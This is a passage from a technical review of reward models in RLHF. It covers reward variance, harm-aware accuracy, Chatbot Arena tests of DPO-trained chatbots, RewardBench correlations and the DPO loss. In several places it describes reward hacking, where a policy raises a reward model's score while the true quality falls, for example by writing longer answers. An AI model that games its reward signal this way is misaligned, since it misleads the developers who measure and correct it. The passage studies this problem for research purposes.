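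Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, each time replacing a different share of its answer pairs, from none to all, with pairs written by the policy, a small open language model called Pythia-2.8B. ArmoRM, a published reward model, supplied the gold reward and decided which answer was better in every pair. The reward model trained only on the dataset's answers was 76.2% accurate on that kind of answer but 58.7% accurate on the policy's. The one trained only on the policy's answers was 63.0% accurate on the dataset's answers and 66.0% on the policy's. A test on the dataset's answers would therefore have favoured the reward model that was worse at judging the policy's. Razin and colleagues found that reward models like that one trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the reward model's score rises while the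 gold reward falls.

The prompts used to measure accuracy also matter. Shang and colleagues found that accuracy on the prompts used for training predicted the gain in gold reward much better than accuracy on RewardBench 2, the benchmark by Malik and colleagues. The correlations between RewardBench 2 accuracy and the gain were negative.

Even when a reward model is tested on the policy's own answers, the result applies only to the policy at the time those answers were collected. After a few hundred training steps, the policy may be writing answers unlike the ones in the test.

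### The size of an error

Accuracy also gives every wrongly ordered pair the same weight. Suppose three answers to one prompt have gold rewards of 10, 9 and 0, and three answers to another have 10, 1 and 0. A reward model that swaps the top two answers on both prompts orders two of the three pairs correctly on each. A policy that learns to give the answer the reward model scores highest loses one point of gold reward on the first prompt and nine on the second.

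The size of the gaps between a reward model's scores matters even when the model ranks the answers correctly. In the earlier example of two equally likely answers, a one-point lead at β = 0.1 made the policy give the better answer almost every time. If the lead were only 0.01, the reward model would be just as accurate, but the policy would give the better answer only 52.5% of the time.

Best-of-n is an exception because it uses only the order of the scores. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n. A reward model could therefore be excellent for choosing among finished answers but poor for training, and researchers could not tell this from its accuracy score.

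### Scores too similar to learn from

In training by policy gradient, the family of methods that includes PPO, small gaps also slow the policy down. The quantity that matters is reward variance, which Razin and colleagues define for one prompt as

reward variance = average of (score − average score)²,

with both averages taken over answers the policy generates. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently drawn answers. If the policy's usual answers all get nearly the same score, the variance is close to zero, however well the reward model orders them.

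Consider four answers that a policy gives equally often, listed from best to worst.

| Answer | Score from a reward model with 100% accuracy | Score from a reward model with 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.03 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.0 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.00 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.015 | 0.325 |
| Reward variance | 0.000125 | 0.157 |

The less accurate reward model puts B, C and D in reverse order, so it gets three of the six pairs wrong. In the simplest kind of policy, each answer has its own adjustable number, called a logit, and raising it makes the answer more likely. Policy gradient changes the logit at this rate:

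rate = probability of the answer × (its score − the average score).

For answer A, the rate is 0.25 × 0.015 = 0.004 under the accurate reward model and 0.25 × 0.675 = 0.169 under the inaccurate one. The reward model with 50% accuracy therefore pushes the policy towards the best answer 45 times as strongly. Its mistakes do little harm because they all concern answers that the policy will soon stop producing.

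Razin and colleagues prove a general version. Their theorem covers any policy that writes an answer piece by piece and uses the standard softmax function to turn logits into probabilities. It assumes very small training steps and exact gradients, where real training estimates the gradient from a sample of answers. Under those conditions, the time needed to raise the average reward on any prompt by a fixed amount is at least

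constant × (average reward variance)^(−1/3).

The variance is that of the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. Dividing it by 1,000 multiplies the minimum time by 10. The constant depends on the size of the desired gain, the KL penalty, the maximum answer length and how sharply the network's outputs change with its weights. The bound applies to both the gold reward and the proxy reward, since a policy that barely changes can't improve much on either. Although low variance guarantees slow training, high variance does not guarantee that training will be fast or lead to good answers.

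Their second theorem concerns policies with a separate logit for every answer, like the one in the example. For any such starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that takes arbitrarily long to produce a given gain in gold reward. Another reward model, with accuracy close to zero, produces the same gain in a time at most proportional to 1/p, where p is the starting probability of one sufficiently good answer. It gives that answer a far higher score than all the others and gets almost everything else wrong. The theorem proves that such reward models exist, but not that accurate reward models usually have low variance. As Razin and colleagues point out, at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly.

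A third theorem, also for policies with separate logits, shows that the best choice of reward model depends on the starting policy. Suppose two reward models each give a high score to a different excellent answer and score all other answers the same. A policy that almost never writes the first answer gets almost constant scores from the first reward model and learns almost nothing from it, but it may learn quickly from the second. The reverse can be true for a policy that almost never writes the second answer, so no single ranking of the reward models is right for both policies.

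To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with their five reward models and a sixth that they made by compressing ArmoRM's scores while preserving their order. This sixth model had perfect accuracy and low variance. They also trained directly on the gold reward. All the scores were on a common scale.

| Reward used in training | Accuracy on the dataset's answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Reward variance |
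|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers only | 63.0% | 66.0% | 0.630 |
| Trained on an even mixture | 75.8% | 64.0% | 0.555 |
| Trained on the dataset's answers only | 76.2% | 58.7% | 0.314 |
| Squeezed gold reward | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |
| Gold reward | 100% | 100% | 0.256 |

Training on the squeezed reward raised the gold reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. Training on a proxy could even raise the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself for the first couple of passes through the prompts. With longer training, however, the gains from a proxy levelled off sooner and could reverse.

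After one pass, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, one of them designed to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation for accuracy may not be typical. Razin and colleagues say the relationship varies with the set of reward models.

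Two further results support using more accurate reward models. Policies trained with them typically reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence from the reference model. When Razin and colleagues tried four public reward models on several policies, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance and produced the largest gain in proxy reward every time, but it was too inaccurate for this to produce a larger gain in gold reward.

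Rescaling the scores to raise a low variance did not change the trends in preliminary experiments, even though multiplying every score by ten multiplies the variance by 100. In practice, training estimates the gradient from a few answers per prompt. When the true gradient is small, that estimate may be mostly noise, and larger scores amplify the noise too.

### A small average error can hide a large one

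The three problems so far concern accuracy, but a reward model can also have a very small average error in its scores and still train a bad policy. The usual measure of the damage is regret, which is the gold reward of the best possible policy minus that of the trained policy. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) state in the subtitle of *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that low training error does not guarantee low regret.

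A single prompt is enough to show when the guarantee fails. Let ε be the reward model's average absolute error over the data, and let d be the share of the data taken up by the rarest answer. Suppose the policy learns to give the answer with the highest proxy reward. It goes wrong only if the reward model overrates that answer or underrates the best one, so the regret is at most the sum of those two errors. Each of the two answers makes up at least d of the data, so their errors contribute at least d times their sum to the average. Therefore

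regret ≤ ε / d.

If every answer is common in the data, a small average error guarantees a small regret. But a language model can write so many different answers that most never appear in any dataset. The bound becomes useless as d approaches zero.

Suppose 1,000 answers are equally common and their gold rewards run from 0 to 0.9. The reward model scores 999 of them perfectly but gives a score of 1 to the other, a worthless answer with a gold reward of 0. The model's average error is 0.001, and it orders at least 99.8% of pairs correctly. However, the policy that maximises the model's score always gives the worthless answer, for a regret of 0.9.

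A KL penalty helps if it is large enough. Suppose the reference model gives each of the 1,000 answers equally often, so its average gold reward is 0.45, and the other scores are evenly spaced. With β = 0.1, the best policy under the penalised objective gives the worthless answer 2.4% of the time and has an average gold reward of 0.78. With β = 0.02, it gives the worthless answer 87% of the time and its average gold reward falls to 0.12, well below the initial 0.45. The reward model's accuracy and average error are the same in both cases, so a developer cannot use either to tell which penalty is safe. Research on overoptimisation covers how the gold reward rises and then falls as optimisation continues.

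### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

If some mistakes ruin a policy and others make no difference, a better measure of reward models would count only the ones that matter. Shang and colleagues try to identify these mistakes. They analyse a single prompt with a finite list of answers, and again assume small steps and exact gradients. They describe each answer's features with a fixed list of numbers, so changing one answer's probability can also change the probabilities of similar answers.

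In the familiar kind of harmful error, the reward model scores a bad answer above the best one, and the policy learns to give the bad answer. Giving a bad answer a middling score can also do harm, by slowing the policy's progress toward a better one.

Other errors do little harm. An answer that scores below the policy's current average generally loses probability anyway, so the size of the error in its score rarely matters unless it is actually the best answer. Errors on answers that the policy almost never writes also have little effect, but only for a limited period of training. The starting probability that counts as safely low shrinks exponentially as training gets longer, so a rare, overrated answer that is harmless in a short run can still take over the policy in a long one, as the worthless answer above did.

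The beneficial errors are less intuitive. Shang and colleagues prove that giving a mediocre answer too low a score can speed up training. One of their simulations has five answers. The best has a gold reward of 1 and a starting probability of 5%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 50%, and three bad ones have a reward of −1 and share the remaining 45%. The average reward is

0.05 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.45 × (−1) = 0.

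If the policy trains on the gold reward and the answers have no features in common, the rule for logits from the earlier example applies. The best answer's logit rises at a rate of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, while the mediocre answer's rises at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, eight times as fast, because the policy gives that answer more often. The best answer's probability falls at first. As the policy concentrates on the mediocre answer, nearly everything it writes gets the same score, so the reward variance falls to near zero and training stalls.

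If the reward model instead mistakenly scores the mediocre answer −1, the average drops to −0.9. The best answer's logit then rises at 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095, almost twice as fast as before, and the mediocre answer's logit falls. Training therefore shifts probability directly towards the best answer.

Reward variance at the start, 0.82 under the gold reward and 0.19 under the faulty one, would have predicted the opposite result. Shang and colleagues note that training here is slowed by the later collapse in variance, which can't be detected by measuring the starting policy.

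The formal theorem has stricter conditions than this simulation. It requires one best answer, one mediocre answer and a group of equally bad ones, all with unrelated features. The bad answers' combined starting probability must be between roughly 5% and 10% of the mediocre answer's reward. Here that means at most 8%, but the simulation uses 45%. The best answer must also start rare. If its starting probability is p, training on the gold reward takes at least a constant times p^(−14/13), while training with the faulty score takes at most a constant times 1/p. As p shrinks, the difference between the two times grows without limit, but the ratio between these bounds grows slowly, increasing only 1.7 times when the best answer is 1,000 times rarer.

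Similarity between answers can reverse the conclusion. If the best answer and the mediocre one share many features, making one more likely also makes the other more likely, so rewarding the mediocre answer can help the policy reach the best one. If they are similar enough, lowering the mediocre answer's reward can stop the policy from ever reaching the best answer. In a real language model, all answers share the same weights, so it is difficult to tell in advance whether a particular error helps or hurts.

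The trap also appears in real language models. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two instructions at once, such as starting with a verb and beginning each word with the next letter of the alphabet. When the reward gave half credit for satisfying one instruction, the policy could learn the easier one and never learn the other. When only satisfying both earned a reward, the policy learned both in roughly half the runs and neither in the rest. Withholding partial credit avoids the trap, but the policy then has to produce a complete solution by chance before it can learn anything.

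### Harm-aware accuracy and win rates

Shang and colleagues turned the benign category into a new measure, harm-aware accuracy, which counts a pair as correct if

score of the rejected answer < the larger of (score of the preferred answer, the policy's average score).

The average is over ten answers that the policy writes to the same prompt before training. Suppose the reward model gives the preferred answer 0.2 and the rejected one 0.5, while the policy's own answers average 0.9. The reward model ranks the pair wrongly, but harm-aware accuracy does not count this as an error, because the policy's answers already score higher on average than both and training is unlikely to move the policy towards either.

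To test the measure, they trained four small language models with each of 13 public reward models, using prompts from UltraFeedback and a policy-gradient method that needs fewer computing resources than PPO. ArmoRM supplied the gold reward and the labels for measuring accuracy. They measured the gain in gold reward and also the win rate on 500 of the training prompts, as judged by a GPT model. The opponent was always the same language model before this training, never a rival's post-trained model.

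For Llama-3.2-3B, the most accurate of the 13 reward models (86.4%) produced the lowest win rate, 64.6%, and the least accurate, RM-Gemma-2B (77.8%), produced the highest, 76.9%. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, RM-Gemma-2B's high variance had not led to gains in gold reward.

The results also show how strongly a reward model's effect depends on the policy. InternLM2-1.8B-Reward had the sixth-highest standard accuracy, at 82.8%. After training on it, Llama-3.2-3B won 70.4% of comparisons with its pre-training-run version, but Llama-3.2-1B won only 0.9%. The smaller model's gold reward also fell sharply on average over three runs, so the poor result was not specific to one run. Harm-aware accuracy did not predict this result either. For Llama-3.2-1B, it was 85.0% for this reward model, the same as for another that produced a win rate of 71.6%.

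Rank correlations calculated from the tables in Shang and colleagues' paper show how well each measure predicted the win rate across the 13 reward models.

| Initial model and opponent | Standard accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | −0.09 | −0.06 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.24 | −0.23 | 0.83 |
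| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.35 |

Harm-aware accuracy was a large improvement on standard accuracy for one of the four models, Llama-3.2-1B. Much of that improvement came from RM-Gemma-2B, which ranked last by standard accuracy but joint fourth by harm-aware accuracy, and had the fourth-highest win rate, 73.3%. For Qwen3-1.7B the two measures were almost identical, presumably because it is a base model without instruction training, and its answers score so low that few rejected answers fall below their average score.

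These numbers only weakly support Shang and colleagues' claim that the harm-aware measures better predict win rates. With 13 reward models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.56 to be clearly distinguishable from chance. Each win rate also comes from a single training run, with a margin of error of about four percentage points for the Llama models, and the win rates of many reward models differ by less than that.

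The measure looks somewhat better as a way to choose one reward model.

| Initial model and opponent | Win rate with the top choice by standard accuracy | Win rate with the top choice by harm-aware accuracy | Highest win rate of the 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 64.6% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 70.8% | 73.7% | 75.5% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | 61.1% | 61.6% | 65.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 96.2% | 96.2% | 96.5% |

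Harm-aware accuracy never led to a worse choice of reward model. But all three improvements came from switching between the same two reward models, and for Llama-3.2-3B and OLMo-2-1B the switch depended on only one or two prompts out of 500.

For three of the four models, the gain in gold reward predicted win rate better than either kind of accuracy, though a developer can measure it only after training the policy. It was still far from perfect, since the reward model that gave Llama-3.2-3B its lowest win rate had produced the sixth-largest gain in gold reward. ArmoRM and the GPT judge may score answers by different criteria. An average gain can also come from large improvements on a few prompts, which add little to a win rate.

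## Head-to-head tests of chatbots trained with reward models

Shang and colleagues used a GPT judge, but Frick and colleagues had Arena's visitors vote. The Arena experiment is the most direct test of whether a better reward model produces a chatbot that wins more comparisons.

### Nine reward models, one chatbot

Frick and colleagues started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that Meta had already post-trained. They picked nine popular, recent reward models with high scores on RewardBench, the first widely used test of reward models. They then trained a separate copy of the chatbot with each reward model, keeping the rest of the training procedure the same.

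The researchers gathered 8,000 prompts, 7,000 of them from Arena users and the rest from two sets of exam-style questions. The base chatbot wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and every reward model scored all 128,000 answers. For each prompt, the highest-scoring answer became the "chosen" one, and an answer from a randomly drawn place in the ranking became the "rejected" one. The researchers then used DPO to train the chatbot on these 8,000 pairs.

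The reward models therefore only labelled the better answer in each pair. DPO uses that label but not the size of the difference in reward, so low reward variance could not slow training as it does with PPO. The answers also came from the base chatbot itself, so the reward models did not have to score unfamiliar text.

From 10 to 16 September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the nine trained chatbots with one another and with three unmodified Meta models. They cast 12,190 blind votes, so each chatbot had about 2,030 battles. The win rates below come from applying Arena's formula to the ratings.

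| Reward model used in training | Rating | 95% interval | Expected win rate against the base | Accuracy on human votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct) | 1228 | 1218–1238 | 57.1% | |
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 1206–1226 | 55.4% | 66.6% |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 1199–1219 | 54.4% | 64.6% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 1194–1212 | 53.7% | 62.1% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 1191–1209 | 53.2% | 59.1% |
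| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 | 1181–1198 | 51.6% | 60.6% |
| None (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the base) | 1178 | 1168–1187 | 50.0% | |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 1166–1185 | 49.7% | 62.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 49.3% | 61.0% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 1163–1180 | 49.1% | 59.3% |
| None (Llama-3-8B-Instruct) | 1152 | 1143–1162 | 46.3% | |

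The nine chatbots were each trained with DPO to favour answers that a different well-regarded reward model had scored highly. Four of them were level with the base model or slightly below it, including the one trained with Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, by far the largest of the nine reward models.

The best-performing chatbot, trained with Athene-RM-70B, would beat the base model in about 55 comparisons out of 100. That margin is small, but Meta's own 70B model, with almost nine times as many parameters, would win only 57. Training with Athene-RM-70B closed 38 points of the 50-point rating gap between the base model and Meta's 70B model, or 32 of 52 after Arena's adjustment for the style of answers.

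The intervals are too wide to support the table's full ranking. The top four trained chatbots have intervals entirely above the base's. The bottom four have intervals that almost coincide with it, so the votes do not show that those reward models did any harm. ArmoRM falls in between. It leads the base by 11 points, but if the errors in two ratings are independent, a difference has to reach about 13 points to be distinguishable from noise. By the same rule, Athene-RM-70B did better than OffsetBias (16 points) but not clearly better than InternLM2-7B-Reward (12 points).

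These intervals cover only the noise in the voting. Frick and colleagues trained one chatbot per reward model, and a second training run with the same reward model might have produced a chatbot that scored several points higher or lower.

No rival company's chatbot took part, so the ratings only show how the nine chatbots compare with each other and with other Llama models. A chatbot with a 55% win rate over the base may not do as well against a competitor's chatbot.

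### Which measures predicted the ratings

Frick and colleagues looked for an inexpensive test of a reward model that would have predicted these ratings. Their main candidate was accuracy on 16,038 earlier Arena votes between 20 leading chatbots. This accuracy had a correlation of 0.71 with the ratings (calculated from their tables) and did better than any other measure they computed from those votes.

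The accuracies fall within a narrow range. A rule that favours the longer answer agreed with 59.8% of the votes, more than three of the nine reward models did. The best judge tested, a panel of language models, agreed with 68.6%.

Frick and colleagues sorted the votes into six overlapping categories, such as coding, mathematics and hard prompts, and put the scores in each category on a common scale. The correlation between accuracy and the ratings rose further as they gave more weight to each reward model's worst categories, and peaked at 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain during training.

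Nemotron-4-340B-Reward and OffsetBias fit this explanation. Their overall accuracies are almost equal, at 59.3% and 59.1%, but Nemotron's varies more across categories. It ranges from 61.9% on instruction-following prompts down to 57.7% on pairs of similar answers, while OffsetBias never drops below 58.6%. The chatbot trained with OffsetBias finished 28 points higher than the one trained with Nemotron. However, the two reward models' lowest accuracies differ by only about one percentage point, so other differences between them probably contributed to the gap.

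Frick and colleagues also tested whether the reward models could tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Accuracy on mathematics problems predicted the ratings better than accuracy on any other subject. Its correlation with the ratings was about 0.75, as high as that of accuracy on the human votes, even though most Arena prompts are not about mathematics. Across all the correctness tests, however, accuracy on the votes was the better predictor.

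A reward model can rank whole chatbots by scoring both answers in every battle and counting each chatbot's wins. Agreement between this ranking and Arena's had almost no correlation with the final ratings of the chatbots trained with the reward models. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B's ranking of the 20 chatbots had a 0.95 correlation with Arena's, but it had the lowest accuracy of the nine reward models on individual votes, and the chatbot trained with it did not improve on the base model.

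Random errors can produce this pattern. Suppose chatbot A's answer is better than chatbot B's in 60% of battles, and a reward model reverses the correct verdict at random 40% of the time. It will count A as the winner in

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%

of battles. Over 10,000 battles that is ample evidence that A is the better chatbot, so the reward model gets the ranking right despite being wrong about two battles in five. DPO has to learn from the individual verdicts. If 40% of 8,000 labels point the wrong way, much of the training cancels itself out.

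The correlations are uncertain because they rest on only nine reward models. The 95% interval for the correlation of 0.71 runs from about 0.1 to 0.93. Much of that correlation also comes from the two Athene models. Among the other seven, the correlation between accuracy and rating is 0.28. Four of the nine people who wrote the paper had also worked on Athene. This cannot have influenced blind votes, but it does make a repetition with other reward models more desirable. The figure of 0.80 is the best of many combinations of measures and categories, some of which would look good by chance.

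Arena's visitors cast both the votes used to measure accuracy and the final votes, and they supplied most of the training prompts. A reward model that predicts their choices has an advantage in an experiment they judge. Accuracy on their votes might predict less about how another group of users would choose.

### Why the highest RewardBench scores went with lower ratings

RewardBench contains 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and measures how often a reward model scores the better one higher. Among the nine reward models, Frick and colleagues found a negative correlation between RewardBench score and Arena rating. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, a 2026 paper, lists RewardBench scores for five of the nine, and the pattern is visible even among those five.

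| Reward model | RewardBench score | Rating of the trained chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 93.1 | 1176 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 92.2 | 1172 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 90.8 | 1189 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 90.2 | 1173 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 89.4 | 1200 |

Frick and colleagues chose reward models that already scored highly, and the five in the table are within four points of one another. In a range that narrow, small quirks of the test can outweigh real differences in quality, so the results don't show that a lower score is better.

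Developers may also have tuned their reward models to RewardBench. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the original test agreed more closely with scores on their replacement, RewardBench 2, for reward models they had trained themselves than for other developers' models. They took this as a possible sign of such tuning. Among 17 of their own reward models, which ranged from very bad to good, RewardBench scores had a correlation of 0.94 with accuracy on the human votes that Frick and colleagues collected. The original test could therefore separate bad reward models from good ones, but this correlation does not show that it is useful for choosing among the best.

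### Good at choosing answers, poor at training

Malik and colleagues tested many more reward models than Frick and colleagues did, though mostly on tasks with right answers. In their best-of-n experiment, the open model Tulu 3 8B SFT generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven benchmarks, and each of 113 reward models selected one. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the average results of their selected answers across the benchmarks.

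We can infer little about winning comparisons from this strong relationship, because only one of the seven benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2, compares answers head to head. The other six test things like mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and following exact instructions.

Malik and colleagues also deliberately used a weak model to write the answers. When they tried stronger chatbots, so many of the 16 answers were correct that the choice among them mattered much less. The 0.87 therefore comes from a setting where a good reward model had plenty of room to help. Developers near the top of a leaderboard, whose chatbots already answer most such questions correctly, can expect less benefit from a reward model with a higher benchmark score.

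The relationship mostly disappeared with reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B SFT by PPO with 17 reward models and averaged the results over nine benchmarks. The starting model scored 54.1, and a version its developers trained by DPO scored 60.3.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the Tulu family, with familiar prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
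| Three from the Tulu family, with deliberately reversed labels | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two from the Tulu family, with unfamiliar prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

(The best-of-16 and PPO columns average different sets of benchmarks, so their numbers are not comparable with each other.)

Very bad reward models produced bad policies, but above a score of about 50, a higher score brought no further gain. The nine reward models in the first row differ by 19 points on RewardBench 2, but their policies differ by only 1.2 points, and the best policy came from the reward model with the second-lowest score. Part of this plateau may arise because Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each run, so a policy that peaked and then declined would look as good as one that stayed at its peak.

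Most surprisingly, PPO with the three reward models in the last row barely improved the policy, even though they had the highest scores of the 17 on RewardBench 2 and the best best-of-16 results. They were also closely related to the policy, since Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct come from the same pretrained Llama model and differ only in their later training. Reducing the KL penalty did not close the gap.

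The reward model's familiarity with the prompts also mattered. Two reward models in the third row shared the policy's starting model but were trained on preference data with different prompts from those used in PPO, and the policies trained with them fell short of the plateau. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe behind a high-scoring reward model to their own chatbot instead of using the finished reward model.

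But a shared origin does not explain the Arena ratings. InternLM2-7B-Reward comes from outside the Llama family and produced the third-best trained chatbot, while Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B comes from a model of the same family and size as the base and produced no gain. The difference may lie in the training method. Frick and colleagues collected all their answers from the base before training began, so their reward models were used much as they would be in best-of-n. In PPO, a reward model must keep scoring new answers as the policy changes.

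But a high score on RewardBench 2 did not guarantee success in that easier setting either. Both Skywork reward models from the Arena experiment are among the benchmark's 20 highest scorers, with 75.8 and 73.1, but neither produced a chatbot that beat the base.

### Larger reward models

The Arena experiment gives little support for choosing the largest available reward model when benchmark scores cannot separate good ones from very good ones. The 340B reward model finished last, and the chatbot trained with InternLM2's 7B version scored 31 points higher than the one trained with its 20B version. Athene's 70B version beat its 8B version by only seven points, which is within the noise.

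Most of those reward models came from different developers and differed in much more than size. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which describes how NVIDIA researchers trained a set of reasoning models, provides a more controlled comparison. The researchers built reward models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters from a single family, Qwen2.5-Instruct, and used each to train the same 7B policy with reinforcement learning. They then measured the resulting policies on ArenaHard, the fixed-opponent benchmark.

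The 72B reward model produced the best ArenaHard result after the researchers adjusted for style. With the 7B reward model, the result was much better before that adjustment than after it, because the training curves showed that the policy was earning reward by writing longer answers. Answer length stayed far steadier with the 72B reward model. The policy trained with the largest reward model also scored about three percentage points higher on a mathematics competition, while coding results hardly differed.

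RewardBench scores rose slightly with model size, from 92.0 to 93.2, 93.6 and 95.2. But Wang and colleagues found that the reward model with the highest score does not always train the best policy, although low-scoring models usually train poor ones. They suspect that small gains above 90 make little difference and that a reward model's resistance to exploitation matters more.

The comparison was probably a little unfair to the smaller reward models. Wang and colleagues say that smaller models give noisier scores and need a KL penalty and some rescaling of the rewards to keep training stable, but the recipe they used for all four sizes had no KL penalty. A developer who added one might get better results with a 7B reward model than they did.

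A reward model's size may also matter more for training than accuracy tests show. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that reward models that output a single score gained little on benchmarks when scaled up to 70B parameters, while those that write out a judgement improved substantially between 7B and 32B. If the main benefit of a large single-score model is that it is harder for a policy to exploit, a test on fixed pairs of answers would not measure most of that benefit.

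### Llama 2 against ChatGPT

*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta trained a chatbot through five rounds of RLHF, named V1 to V5, and compared it with a rival's product along the way. Annotators kept supplying new preference data, which Meta used to train new reward models and then the next version of the chatbot. To choose among candidate versions, the researchers looked first at how much the reward had risen. They saved human evaluation for major versions because it was slow and expensive.

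Meta's researchers reasoned that, other things being equal, a better reward model "can be directly translated into an improvement for Llama 2-Chat". Later experiments show how much depends on that condition. There was also an early warning in Meta's own training, where V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines even though the chatbot was improving overall. Until then, each version had learned only from the best answers of the version before it. Meta fixed the problem by including top answers from all the earlier rounds.

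Meta's own reward models rated Llama 2-Chat above ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after its third version. The researchers recognised that these scores might be biased towards a chatbot trained to maximise them, so they also had GPT-4 compare the two chatbots' answers, shown in random order. The final version of Llama 2-Chat won more than 60% of these comparisons, a smaller margin than under the reward models.

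Human raters showed almost no overall preference between the 70B version and ChatGPT. On about 4,000 helpfulness prompts, with three raters for each, the 70B version won 36% of comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. Counting each tie as half a win, its win rate was 51.8%.

*Llama 2* reports margins of error of one to two percentage points for its human evaluation, so the lead was narrow at best. The raters also often disagreed with each other, especially when two chatbots were closely matched.

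So the win rate against the same rival shrank as the judge became more independent of the training. Some of that decline may come from the prompts, because the automated judges scored answers to 584 helpfulness and 1,586 safety prompts, while the human raters saw a different set that covered only helpfulness and had no coding or reasoning questions. The human comparison also tested a finished model, so it cannot show whether people's preference for Llama 2-Chat grew along with the reward from round to round. Meta checked whether reward and human preference were diverging by scoring answers with a second reward model, trained on a wider range of public data, and did not find a divergence.

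### Recent tests against outside chatbots

Very few recent studies measure both how far training raised the reward and how often people prefer the resulting chatbot to a rival's current one. Work from 2026 tends to measure only one of the two.

*R-Align* (2026) compared two reward models that write out a judgement, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which had similar accuracy on standard tests, including the human votes from Frick and colleagues. When each was used to train the same 8B policy, the reward climbed steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B the policy kept improving on a broad set of benchmarks, but with RRM-32B its average score collapsed. These are benchmark averages, though, and a policy can lose marks on science and coding tests without losing votes in the same proportion.

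*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports a small blind test in which human annotators compared a policy trained with reinforcement learning with the same policy before that training. The majority of annotators preferred the trained policy on 50.7% of prompts and the original on 8.7%, which makes a win rate of 71% if each remaining prompt counts as half a win. The majority verdict of four language-model judges gives 75%, so people and automated judges agreed fairly well here.

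*Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a reward model and measured their win rates against outside opponents on two standard benchmarks. One benchmark compares each trained model with GPT-4-0314, the March 2023 version of GPT-4, and the other with GPT-4-Turbo. Both use a GPT model as the judge. Fixed opponents make results comparable across papers, but by 2026 these two were years behind the chatbots a new model would meet on Arena.

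## Loss and win rate when no separate reward model is used

Developers who train with DPO don't use a separate reward model, so they monitor the DPO loss instead of reward-model accuracy or proxy reward. This loss can also mislead them, because it can fall throughout training while the policy wins fewer comparisons.

### The DPO loss

DPO starts from the rule that the best policy for penalised reward weights the reference model's answers by e^(reward/β). Rearranging this rule gives an answer's reward in terms of its probability under each model:

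reward = β × log(policy's probability / reference model's probability) + constant.

The constant is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels out of the gap between two answers. Putting that gap into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss for one pair:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))]).

Here π is the policy's probability for an answer and π_ref is the reference model's. The first logarithm measures how much more likely training has made the preferred answer, and the second does the same for the rejected one. Their difference multiplied by β is the margin, which σ converts into the probability that the preferred answer wins. With a smaller β, the policy's probabilities must move further to produce the same margin. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so at first both logarithms are zero and every pair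 has a loss of −log 0.5, or 0.693.

Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model gives the preferred answer a probability of 1% and the rejected one 2%. After training, the policy gives them 0.5% and 0.1%. The logarithms of the ratios of new to reference probability are −0.69 and −3.00, so the margin is 0.23 and the loss is 0.585, down from 0.693 when the policy matched the reference model. The loss has fallen even though the policy produces the preferred answer half as often. The 2.4 percentage points of probability that the pair lost have gone to other answers, which may be better or worse than either.

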